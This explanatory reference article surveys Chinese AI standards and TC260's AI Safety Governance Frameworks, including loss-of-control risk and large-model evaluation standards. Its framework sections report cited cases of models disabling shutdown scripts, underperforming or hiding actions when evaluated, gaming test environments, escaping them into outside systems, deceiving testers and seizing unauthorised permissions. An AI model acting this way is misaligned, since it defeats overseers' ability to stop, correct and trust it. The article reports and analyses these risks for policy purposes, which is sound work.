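# Chinese standards for AI agents, embodied robots and frontier model risks, 2024 to 2026

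## What are these standards, and who is writing them?

Chinese AI standards are technical documents that specify how developers should build, test and run AI systems. Committees of officials, companies and research institutes draft them, and the state's standards authorities publish the national ones. Since 2024 the committees have begun writing standards for large models, software agents that act for a user, and robots that run on AI. Over the same period TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. The two later editions name loss of control as a risk, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The frameworks are not binding, so whether a Chinese developer must address that risk depends largely on the standards and the regulations that cite them. Most of the standards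 are voluntary, unfinished or both.

The standards available to developers today depend on the product. Large language models have finished standards. GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of training data, and the GB/T 45288 series covers large models more generally, including their evaluation. For agents, such as one that books train tickets through phone apps, there are seven new national standards on identity codes, discovery and tool calls. 赵 (2026) reported their publication for the state news agency Xinhua in June, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*. In July, China's standards administration approved a project to write a mandatory security standard for agents, as 宜 (2026) reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. TC260 has less for makers of humanoid robots. Its secretariat released a technical report on industrial embodied AI on 31 March 2026, according to *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week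 of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards work. These makers would probably look first to MIIT/TC8, a separate committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

### Agents, embodied AI and frontier models

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with some independence by calling tools and other software. For example, an agent can open a booking app, pick a train and pay, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about train times. Chinese definitions differ. 赵 describes a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The planned mandatory standard has a more practical test. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), it applies to applications, on a device or in the cloud, that can invoke system or local tools to carry out operations for the user. A phone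 assistant that sets an alarm on command arguably meets this test but not 赵's description. SESEC also notes a complaint that the definition of an agent remains unclear, which is a serious problem for a binding standard because the definition determines which companies have to comply.

Embodied AI perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. The humanoid is the familiar example, but a factory arm that plans its own movements from camera images also counts. Drafting of global guidelines for industrial embodied intelligence began in July 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) lists topics including perception of the environment, autonomous planning, cooperation among several agents and natural interaction with people. Much of that list would also fit a software agent, but the hazard differs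 because a robot's bad decision can injure someone standing next to it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable available. Which models qualify changes with every major release, but a standard needs a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the federal government to set criteria for "covered frontier models". None of the project titles that SESEC lists for TC260's AI working group in spring 2026 contains the term "frontier model". The closest title refers to government use of large-scale models, though titles are weak evidence of content.

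### How binding the documents are

The letters in front of a Chinese standard's number show its legal force. GB alone marks a mandatory national standard, and China's Standardization Law prohibits companies from producing, selling, importing or supplying goods or services that don't meet it. GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which a company may ignore unless a regulation or contract cites it or the company declares that its product conforms. GB/Z marks a national guidance document, which the authorities use when a technology is changing too fast for a settled standard.

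Below the national level, ministries issue industry standards for their own sectors. MIIT's recommended telecommunications standards, for example, carry the letters YD/T. Industry associations and alliances write association standards, which bind only those who agree to use them. TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides. These short technical documents are not binding, and the secretariat can produce one much faster than a committee can finish a national standard.

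A practice guide can matter more than its rank suggests. In March 2026 the secretariat released a draft guide on internet-connected consumer cameras for comment. SESEC says the guide is the testing basis for a new government cybersecurity label. At the time, a national standard on the same cameras was only a proposal. *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (王 and 萧, 2026) reports that by 14 September officials had released a list of cameras registered under the label, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The guide therefore seems to have reached the market within about six months, well ahead of the standard. The same could happen for agents or robots if regulators built a scheme around one of TC260's guides.

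Some texts that resemble standards fall outside this system. On 4 November 2026 twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a self-discipline pledge on agents, according to Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The signatories promised risk assessment, monitoring and cut-offs for abnormal behaviour. The pledge is voluntary and lacks the legal standing of a GB or even a GB/T.

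### From proposal to publication

A national standard begins as a proposal, which a working group discusses. If the proposal succeeds, the Standardization Administration of China approves it as a formal project and gives it a plan number, in which Q marks a mandatory project and T a recommended one. The drafters write a working draft, then a draft for comment, which they revise after public consultation. Experts review the revised text before the authorities approve and publish it. The standard usually takes effect some months after publication.

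In practice the steps overlap. WG9, TC260's working group on AI safety and security, has a project on how to assess the maturity of an AI system's security, from training to daily operation. SESEC's agenda lists it as a draft for comment at the meetings that began on 31 March 2026, but it received its plan number, 20262850-T-469, only on 1 June, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. Public consultation ran from 26 August to 25 October, according to USITO (2026), which represents US technology companies in China. The working group therefore seems to have had a text almost five months before the public consultation opened.

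Regulation can also delay mandatory standards. One WG9 project sets security requirements for AI services that imitate human companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, issued the corresponding rules in April 2026, and the drafters then had to revise their text to match. SESEC reports that WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027.

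### The committees

Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance. SESEC reports that by April 2026 the committee had published more than 400 national standards and had over 80 more in development. Many of the published standards cover cryptography, authentication and the protection of personal information, and AI is a recent addition to the programme. The committee invited organisations to join WG9 on 20 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership*, 2026) and formally established the group within a fortnight. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its 89 founding members included the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

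SC42 is China's national subcommittee for AI standards. It belongs to TC28, the national committee for information technology standards, and is separate from the international ISO/IEC committee of the same number. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes it as a national body dedicated to AI. Its work covers more than security. SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025* lists chips, the fit between software and hardware, agents and AI applications among the subjects on which SC42 planned to advance standards. The Standards Week drew more than 400 people and included discussions in twelve working groups.

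MIIT also has its own standards committees, MIIT/TC1 for AI and MIIT/TC8 for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. Their work can contribute to national standards. According to 宜, when China Mobile helped lead the drafting of the mandatory agent standard, it drew on earlier research by MIIT's AI committee and other bodies.

The CAC and MIIT sides overlap. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is involved in nearly all of the work. It acts as TC260's secretariat, its staff present SC42's progress reports, and it is one of three lead drafters of the mandatory agent standard. MIIT issued the overall plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), jointly with other bodies, including the Communist Party office that doubles as the CAC. The plan covers AI technology as well as its uses in industry.

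### The 2026 meetings and the list of projects

TC260 opened its first Standards Week of 2026 in Zhuhai on 31 March. Four of the eight plenary speeches dealt with AI security, and WG9 held its first meeting. Of the two SESEC documents on that meeting, the news account lists eight new project proposals and the agenda lists six. The agenda also includes two items on agents with similar titles, a new proposal called "Basic Specification for Agent Security" and a draft called "General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application". One of them presumably became the mandatory standard, but the English translations do not show which.

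WG9 met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The titles of these standards are less well known to outsiders than their number, and some may be the spring projects at a later stage. A third meeting followed on 18 July at the Shanghai laboratory. It is described in 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a self-published post that deserves some caution. According to its headline, AI security standards for six fields would soon go out for public comment.

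The list changed, although no public account of an autumn meeting has been found. A meeting may still have taken place. TC260's August consultation covered seven drafts, and only one, the AI maturity method, concerned AI. None of the seven titles in USITO's notice matches a set of AI standards for six fields.

The table gives the main projects in order of the latest date known for each.

| Project | Body | Type | Stage and date | Subject | Public text | Source |
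|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI standardisation guidelines | MIIT with other bodies | Planning guide | Issued 2024 | Which AI standards China should write | Yes | MIIT |
| GB/T 45288 series | SC42 | Recommended | Published 2025 | Large models, including evaluation | Yes | – |
| GB/T 45652-2025 | TC260 | Recommended | Published 2025 | Security of pre-training and fine-tuning data | Yes | SESEC |
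| Reports on agents and on industrial embodied AI | TC260 secretariat | Technical reports | Released 31 March 2026 | Background for later standards | Yes | SESEC |
| Data processing by AI agents | TC260's data security group, WG8 | National standard | Proposed spring 2026 | Limits on what data an agent collects, stores and passes on | Summary | SESEC |
| Classification and grading of AI application security | WG9 | National standard | Draft for comment on the spring 2026 agenda | Sorting AI applications by security level | Title | SESEC |
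| Human-like interactive AI services | WG9 | Mandatory | Under revision after April 2026 | Security of companion-style services | Summary | SESEC |
| AI code generation services | WG9 | Recommended | Project approved 1 June 2026 | Security requirements and test methods | Summary | 植德律师事务所 |
| Agent interconnection, seven parts | Market regulator announced it | National standards | Published June 2026 | Identity, discovery, interaction and tool calls | Yes | 赵 |
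| Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence | Launched at the World AI Conference | International guidelines | Drafting began 17 July 2026 | AI-driven machines in manufacturing | Topic list | Shanghai Municipal Government |
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | CAC, WG9 | Mandatory | Project approved July 2026 | Security of agents offered to the public | Summary | 宜 |
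| AI Safety Governance Framework, three editions | TC260 | Non-binding framework | September 2024, September 2025, 14 September 2026 | Risks of AI and measures against them | Yes | 王 and 萧 |
| AI security maturity assessment | WG9 | Recommended | Consultation 26 August to 25 October 2026 | Rating security from training to operation | Draft | USITO |

Anyone can read the published standards and a draft that is out for consultation. For the two mandatory projects, outsiders have had to rely on summaries, mainly SESEC's, and several of WG9's other proposals are little more than titles. The summaries can quickly go out of date. SESEC expected "significant revisions" to the standard on human-like services within weeks of the meeting that discussed it.

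## What do the governance frameworks of 2025 and 2026 say about loss of control?

TC260's clearest statements about AI escaping human control are in its governance frameworks, which it publishes in full in Chinese and English. The committee released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The 2024 text already described AI escaping human control, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but TC260 made preventing it a governing principle only in the 2025 edition.

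### What the term covers

The Chinese literature does not define loss of control (失控) for an AI system, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The study therefore starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is keeping a thing within bounds and correcting it along the way. It says control can fail when the thing stops running according to set rules or people's wishes, or when people lose the ability to operate and manage it.

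A machine can break its rules while people still control it, as when a factory arm swings the wrong way and the worker beside it cuts the power. An agent that keeps working after its user orders it to stop is a more serious case, because the user can no longer correct it. Loss of control in the strict sense is a failure of this more serious kind, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

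The frameworks use "loss of control" more loosely. Framework 2.0 contains a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks. That warning is about a terrorist learning something dangerous from an AI system that is doing what its user wants. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), an entry on robots that work in groups mentions a single unit going out of control (单体失控), which may just mean a malfunction. The number of times the phrase appears is therefore a poor guide to how seriously TC260 takes loss of control in the strict sense.

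### Framework 2.0

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre, which also works under the CAC. The acknowledgements include the country's most influential government-linked technical organisations, leading research labs, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think the text could become a foundation for later policy because such a wide range of organisations helped to write it. Some of the companies that helped to write its warnings would also have to follow any resulting standard.

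The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a flawed algorithm or insecure training data. Application risks arise when people use AI, for example when a criminal has a chatbot write scam messages. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment. This class was new in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which gives examples including job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education.

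The most dramatic passage on loss of control seems to belong to the derivative class of risks, since China Daily quotes it just after a warning about AI's growing use of electricity, land and water. The official English version says it "cannot be excluded" that AI will one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power", and that this would create "risks of vying with humanity for control".

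This is a striking statement for a standards committee to publish, but it would be hard to turn into a standard because it combines things a laboratory could test with things it couldn't. A tester can give a model a server and some credentials, set it an unrelated task, and see whether it copies itself to another machine. But there is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system could evade its operators without being self-aware. The passage also places the danger after a future leap, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to do anything yet.

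Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the expert explainers of the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that he ranked the framework's discussion of extreme risks among its most important updates because it brought existential risks "into policy considerations". His examples were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

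The countermeasures are more modest than the warning. An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the framework recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker automatically cuts off a system that crosses a limit, such as a spending cap, while one-click control presumably lets an operator halt the system by hand.

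Requiring human decisions at critical stages and providing a stop button are both sensible ideas, but each leaves a hard problem unsolved. An agent may take hundreds of small steps, none of which looks critical by itself, so the first requirement depends heavily on who defines a critical stage. A stop button works only if the system can't interfere with it, and a year later TC260 itself cited reports of models that had disabled their shutdown scripts.

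The framework's main countermeasure against weapons knowledge is to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This only partly protects against misuse, since the framework also lists risks from systems that retrieve documents while answering a question. It does little about autonomy, because a model trained without any chemistry could still keep running after being told to stop.

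### What Framework 3.0 changed

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre helped draft it, according to the official notice on Xinhua's website, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026). A commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies were involved. The drafters write in the preface that over the past year AI had been moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and that products such as personal assistants and phones with built-in agents were bringing this ability to ordinary users.

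The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next. The drafters write that AI has "already shown" a "self-accelerating trend" of this kind (translated from the Chinese). They ask whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and they call for attention and vigilance.

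This warning is stronger in Chinese than in some English accounts. In the summary printed with *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend. The Chinese text (已显现出) describes the trend as already visible and is uncertain only about where it leads. However, the preface gives no evidence for this claim, and its call for vigilance gives developers nothing to comply with because vigilance can't be audited.

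The more useful changes are in the list of risks. Framework 3.0 keeps the three classes, and loss of control appears in each. Escape from human control remains a derivative risk, as in 2025. Among the inherent risks, TC260 lists "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

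This entry keeps "acquiring external resources" almost unchanged from the 2025 passage, but adds that the model acts without authorisation and does so to finish a task. It does not require a leap in intelligence or mention self-awareness, self-replication or a desire for power. A fairly ordinary model with a badly chosen goal and too much access would fit it. Testers can also look for these behaviours, which makes the entry a much better starting point for a standard.

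TC260 supports the entry with a box of incidents. According to the industry reports it cites, some models have altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep running after a user ordered them to stop. Others lowered their performance or hid their actions after detecting that they were being evaluated. Models have also exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broken out of it and intruded into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges for controlling and interrupting AI, and for the validity of safety tests.

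The box includes no model names or dates. The intrusion resembles the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, which Thorbecke's column also covers. TC260 is relaying reports rather than publishing its own tests, so the box does not independently confirm any of the cases. It does show that the committee now treats them as a reason for policy, whereas the comparable passage in 2025 began with "in the future".

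Agents and embodied AI each have their own heading among the application risks. The entries for agents cover the misuse of identities and permissions, errors in reasoning and planning, unsafe tool calls, and the corruption or theft of an agent's memory. Most of these are familiar security problems, such as stolen credentials, poisoned tools or more access than an agent needs. The entry on planning comes closer to loss of control, because an agent may misread its user's intention or drift from the intended path, but the causes listed are design limits, changes in the environment and outside interference.

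The entries for embodied AI begin with faulty perception, which can happen when an attacker fools a sensor or the light suddenly changes. The robot may then make a bad decision that damages equipment or injures people. Another entry covers close contact between people and robots, including emotional dependence, and a further one covers groups of robots. TC260 warns that one failing unit in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles can set off a chain of failures across the system. This is a real hazard, but it has more to do with coupling between machines than with a machine resisting its operators.

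A separate entry on cyberattacks returns to loss of control in the strict sense. An agent with a legitimate goal may form the intention to attack, carry out the attack by itself and break through security boundaries, which could cause a large incident with no warning. An accompanying box explains that developers give agents network access and the power to run programs and handle files, so faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations if behavioural constraints, isolation and real-time monitoring are all too weak. The document also reports that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks, escaped the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

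Framework 3.0 also keeps the principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The principle begins with the need to prevent "prominent risks" such as agents going out of control, then calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Elsewhere in its principles, Framework 3.0 promises timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

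The document also covers many other subjects. The same principles make innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. Of the 17 entries on inherent risk, only the one on unexpected behaviour deals directly with a model acting against its instructions. Another concerns foreign export controls, which the document describes as a malicious attempt to block the global supply chain. OhmyNews contrasts the breadth of the Chinese list, which also includes ideological security, cultural diversity and carbon targets, with the debate in the US Congress, which concentrates on how powerful the models are.

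A long list of risks doesn't show which ones officials will act on. When Framework 2.0 came out, Sheehan and Singer noted that China's binding AI rules had been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs. They didn't expect these priorities to change soon. Framework 3.0 covers loss of control at greater length and with better evidence, but it can't show by itself that the priorities have changed.

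### How the frameworks grade risk

Both editions rate a risk by the intelligence of the system, what people use it for, and the scale of that use. Framework 2.0 set five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 intended sector regulators, such as those for health or transport, to adapt the scheme to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic".

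The 2026 edition devotes a three-page appendix to the grading principles. The main change seems to be in how grades are used. Under the principles, those who apply them should grade a risk and then match their response to the grade. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央广网, describes this closer match as a difference from earlier editions. OhmyNews lists the five levels and the detailed rules for each industry among the 2026 additions, but SESEC's account shows that the levels date from 2025.

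The three factors work well for products and less well for models still in the laboratory. A ticket-booking agent with fifty million users, for example, scores high on scale, and a regulator can easily describe its purpose. An unreleased model that a developer is testing on its own servers has no users and no settled purpose, so only its level of intelligence could give it a high grade. A sector regulator who lowered the grade because of the model's small scale would rate it as fairly safe during testing, even though the break-out that TC260 describes in its box of incidents happened at that stage.

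A standard is needed to turn these principles into a usable method. Ten days after the release of Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft one on classification and grading, and by spring 2026 a draft for comment was on WG9's agenda. The draft's title refers to AI applications, which suggests it may have the same difficulty with unreleased models.

### Open-source models

Sheehan and Singer's sharpest criticism of Framework 2.0 concerns open-source models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and change them. Framework 2.0 identifies two dangers: flaws in a base model can pass into every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". As a countermeasure, it proposes only that the assessment of how security flaws spread "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer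 understandably call this unsatisfying. The proposal addresses accidental flaws but barely covers deliberate misuse.

Framework 3.0 contains a better diagnosis, which is that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot update or repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. For loss of control, the point about repair matters most. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and runs it as an agent on a private server, the original developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off, so any measure the developer controls has to come before release.

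It is much less clear that safeguards have kept pace with the risks. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, as saying that Framework 3.0 calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain. Wang Zhiwei is an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to draft the framework. In the same week, he told the state broadcaster, in a report carried by 央广网, that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

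A full answer to the criticism would tell developers what to do before publishing a model's weights. It might require them to test how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards and what the altered model can then do, and to withhold the weights if the results are bad enough. Neither Wen nor Wang mentions such a rule. By their accounts, the third edition improves on the second mostly in how it explains the problem.

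### What a non-binding framework can do

Framework 3.0 is not legally binding, though a developer that ignores it may break another rule that covers the same conduct. Wen accepts that the framework is not mandatory but calls it a "benchmark" that regulators may follow when they manage the risks of AI products and oversee companies. He also expects companies that adopt its recommendations to win users' trust.

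A yardstick of this kind could matter where the law is general. Suppose a company has a broad legal duty to keep its service secure, and its agent empties a customer's bank account. An investigator deciding what a careful company would have done could point out that the published framework lists excessive authorisation as a known risk. The company would then find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem. The framework itself would not create the legal duty. Wen gives no example of a regulator using the framework in this way, so his view remains a reasonable prediction.

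The frameworks have a longer record as plans for standards. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Both are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its text into binding standards and rules much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect.

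That precedent is only weak evidence that standards on loss of control will come as quickly. Labels on generated content help the Party control information, which was already its main concern, and they are easy to check for. A standard on models that deceive their testers would need methods that laboratories are still working out. Sheehan and Singer themselves describe the science of AI evaluation as immature, in China and elsewhere, and judge that China lags behind the United States in testing for frontier risks.

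Officials have begun to describe how testing might work. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster that assessment should combine companies' own evaluations, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, and that tests should change as the technology does. The arrangement is plausible, but only a regulation or a mandatory standard could require companies to accept outside checks.

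Framework 3.0 also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try out new products under supervision and with some room for error. (Testers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated environment for containing a model.) According to OhmyNews, the framework envisages entry criteria for each field and conditions for exempting participants from liability. A supervised trial could limit a risky agent to small-scale use until its developer had shown that people can stop it. But exemption from liability weakens the developer's incentive to make sure of this.

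China also uses the frameworks in diplomacy. On 15 September 2026, the day after the third edition came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it while answering questions about warnings from the US AI industry. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as calling for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC's announcement of Framework 2.0, which lists cooperation on AI safety through multilateral bodies among the framework's aims.

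Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second edition of the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC launched it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and the first edition had led to standards in China. Their argument is fairly persuasive for the document as a whole but weaker for the passages on loss of control, because the finished standards they point to deal with labelling. Those passages could still be meant for foreign readers. A better test is whether the frameworks' warnings reappear as requirements in standards that Chinese companies have to meet.

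### Seven requirements for a standard

That test depends on what a standard on loss of control would contain. The table lists seven requirements and the passages that suggest them. The list is this reference's interpretation of Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0. TC260 has not published it as a checklist, and its drafters might well choose other requirements.

| Requirement | What a standard would have to specify | Basis in the frameworks | Source |
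|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Which dangerous abilities to test for, and how to catch a model that hides them | Entry on models that deceive testers and conceal their abilities (3.0) | TC260 |
| Permission limits | Which tools, accounts and data a system may use | Entries on unauthorised access and excessive authorisation (3.0) | TC260 |
| Human approval | Which actions must wait for a person's decision | Final human decision-making authority (2.0) | Sheehan and Singer |
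| Monitoring | What to record, and which events trigger a warning | Principle on technical monitoring and early warning (3.0) | TC260 |
| A means of stopping | How to halt a system that can alter its own software | Circuit breakers and one-click control (2.0), cases of disabled shutdown scripts (3.0) | Sheehan and Singer, TC260 |
| Incident response | Who contains the damage, who must hear of it and how soon | Principle on emergency response (3.0) | TC260 |
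| Thresholds | Which test results hold back further development or release | Matching of measures to risk grades (3.0) | TC260 |

The requirements depend on one another. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its software tests, and the agent finds it can do so by taking over an employee's account. A permission limit should block the attempt. If the limit has a gap, monitoring should reveal the unusual login, but that helps only if someone can then stop the agent from outside, with controls it has no permission to change. Human approval would catch the takeover only if the standard counts the use of a new account as a critical step. So a standard that covers only three or four of the seven requirements may offer less protection than a reader would expect from that count.

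Appendix 2 of Framework 3.0, a nine-page framework for managing the risks of agents, partly overlaps with the list of seven. Both include minimal permissions and human sign-off for high-risk operations, but the list is also meant to apply to models and robots.

The list leaves out alignment, the effort to train a model to act as its developers intend, although TC260 names insufficient alignment during training as a cause of unreliable safety mechanisms. The omission is understandable because an inspector can't examine a model's values directly. An inspector can examine the model's behaviour in tests and the controls around it, and the list already covers both. Better alignment should improve test results, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

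Of the seven requirements, thresholds have the least support in the texts. Matching stronger measures to higher grades of risk implies that at some grade the right measure is to wait. The principles of Framework 3.0 don't say so, and their promise of "timely measures" against threats to human survival sets no level at which a developer must pause. Thresholds are on the list because the other six requirements all assume that they will work. If a model can hide its abilities from testers and disable its own shutdown script, the developer needs a rule for when the controls fail. For an open-source model, the developer needs that rule before anyone can download the weights.

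## What do the large-model evaluation standards measure?

TC260 warned in Framework 3.0 that a model may hide its real abilities from testers. China's national standards for testing large models could address this risk, but the main ones, the GB/T 45288 series developed by SC42, mostly measure how useful a model is, such as how well it sorts documents, translates or writes code. Part 2 also includes a short scale for harmful answers. Neither the text of Part 2 nor the outlines of the other two published parts include a test of whether a model could do something dangerous or keep acting against instructions.

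### The parts of GB/T 45288

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), and the national standards administration have jointly issued three parts. SC42 was drafting four more in December 2025.

| Part | Subject | Type | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General requirements | Recommended | Published 28 February 2025 | SAMR |
| 2 | Evaluation metrics and methods | Recommended | Published 28 February 2025 | SAMR |
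| 3 | Maturity of a supplier's services | Recommended | Published 24 January 2025 | SAMR |
| 4 | Computer vision models | Recommended | In development, December 2025 | SESEC |
| 5 | Multimodal models | Recommended | In development, December 2025 | SESEC |
| 6 | Code models | Guidance (GB/Z) | In development, December 2025 | SESEC |
| 7 | Speech models | Guidance (GB/Z) | In development, December 2025 | SESEC |

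SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives a different publication date, 29 December 2025, for all three finished parts. The earlier dates are almost certainly right, because the cover of Part 2 shows 28 February and an electronic copy has a time stamp from March.

Part 1 of SAMR's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the components of a large-model system, from computing resources and tools to data, the model itself and its applications in industry. It defines a large model as a deep learning model that learns from a large amount of data, can handle complex tasks and generalises to some extent. A note adds that such a model generally has at least 100 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. This is a very low threshold, since a model of that size can run on a phone. The broad definition suits a standard for the whole market, but it can't identify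 the few frontier models that a rule on dangerous capabilities would cover.

Part 3 of SAMR's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out how to rate suppliers of three kinds of service: providing a platform for large models, developing or customising a model for a client, and running one. An assessor scores the supplier in each area, weights the scores and converts the result into a maturity level. The standard's definition of a platform excludes the model, so a company could presumably earn a good rating for its platform whatever the quality of the models on it.

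CESI led the drafting of all three parts. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei Cloud and the model developers Zhipu and Baichuan also worked on Part 2, so many of the companies that would take the test helped write it. This is common in standards work and brings in people who know the technology. It also makes a standard less likely to include a test that the drafters' own products might fail. According to SESEC, Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop Parts 1 and 2.

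### Which abilities Part 2 tests

SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025) divides a model's abilities into understanding and generation. It lists 30 typical tasks for understanding, including sorting texts, reasoning about causes, answering questions about a video and recognising a speaker's voice. It lists another 16 for generation, including producing summaries, translations, computer code, images and speech.

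The standard sorts models into seven types by the data they handle and assigns tasks to each type, so no model has to attempt all 46. A text-only model has 17 tasks, 12 basic and 5 "enhanced". The basic tasks include classification, common-sense reasoning, conversation and translation. The enhanced ones are handling long documents, doing mathematics, understanding code, writing code and producing structured data. A tester moves on to the enhanced tasks only after the model passes the basic ones, but Part 2 doesn't set a pass mark, so the tester has to choose one.

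Two of the 17 tasks come fairly close to what an agent does. In task decomposition, the model breaks a complex job into steps in a sensible order. The code-understanding task includes finding faults in a program. Both abilities matter for autonomy, because an agent has to plan and an attacker needs to find weaknesses in software. But the tester marks only the model's written answer. The model doesn't have to call a tool or log in to an account, and nobody observes what it does when a step fails.

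### How a tester builds the test and computes the score

The tester first assembles at least 200 questions for each ability, or at least 3,400 for a text model if each of its 17 tasks counts as one ability. The questions can come from user surveys, human experts or established datasets, and must cover a range of subjects and situations. The tester should combine public data with newly written items, protect privacy and update the collection regularly. A separate national standard governs how people label the data.

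For a model with a programming interface, the tester writes a script that submits the questions in batches. Otherwise the tester uses the website or app. Either way, the tester runs the test three times and averages the results. A computer can mark the answers against a key, trained people can mark them, or another large model can judge them with some human checking.

Part 2 gives formulas for scoring classification but no worked example, so here is a made-up one. Suppose a city government wants a model to pick out complaints from residents' messages. The test set has 200 messages, of which 40 are complaints. The model labels 50 messages as complaints and is right about 32 of them. It therefore misses 8 complaints, wrongly flags 18 other messages and correctly leaves 142 unflagged.

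| Measure | Meaning | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels ÷ all messages | (32 + 142) ÷ 200 = 87% |
| Recall | Complaints found ÷ all complaints | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% |
| Precision | Correct flags ÷ all flags | 32 ÷ 50 = 64% |
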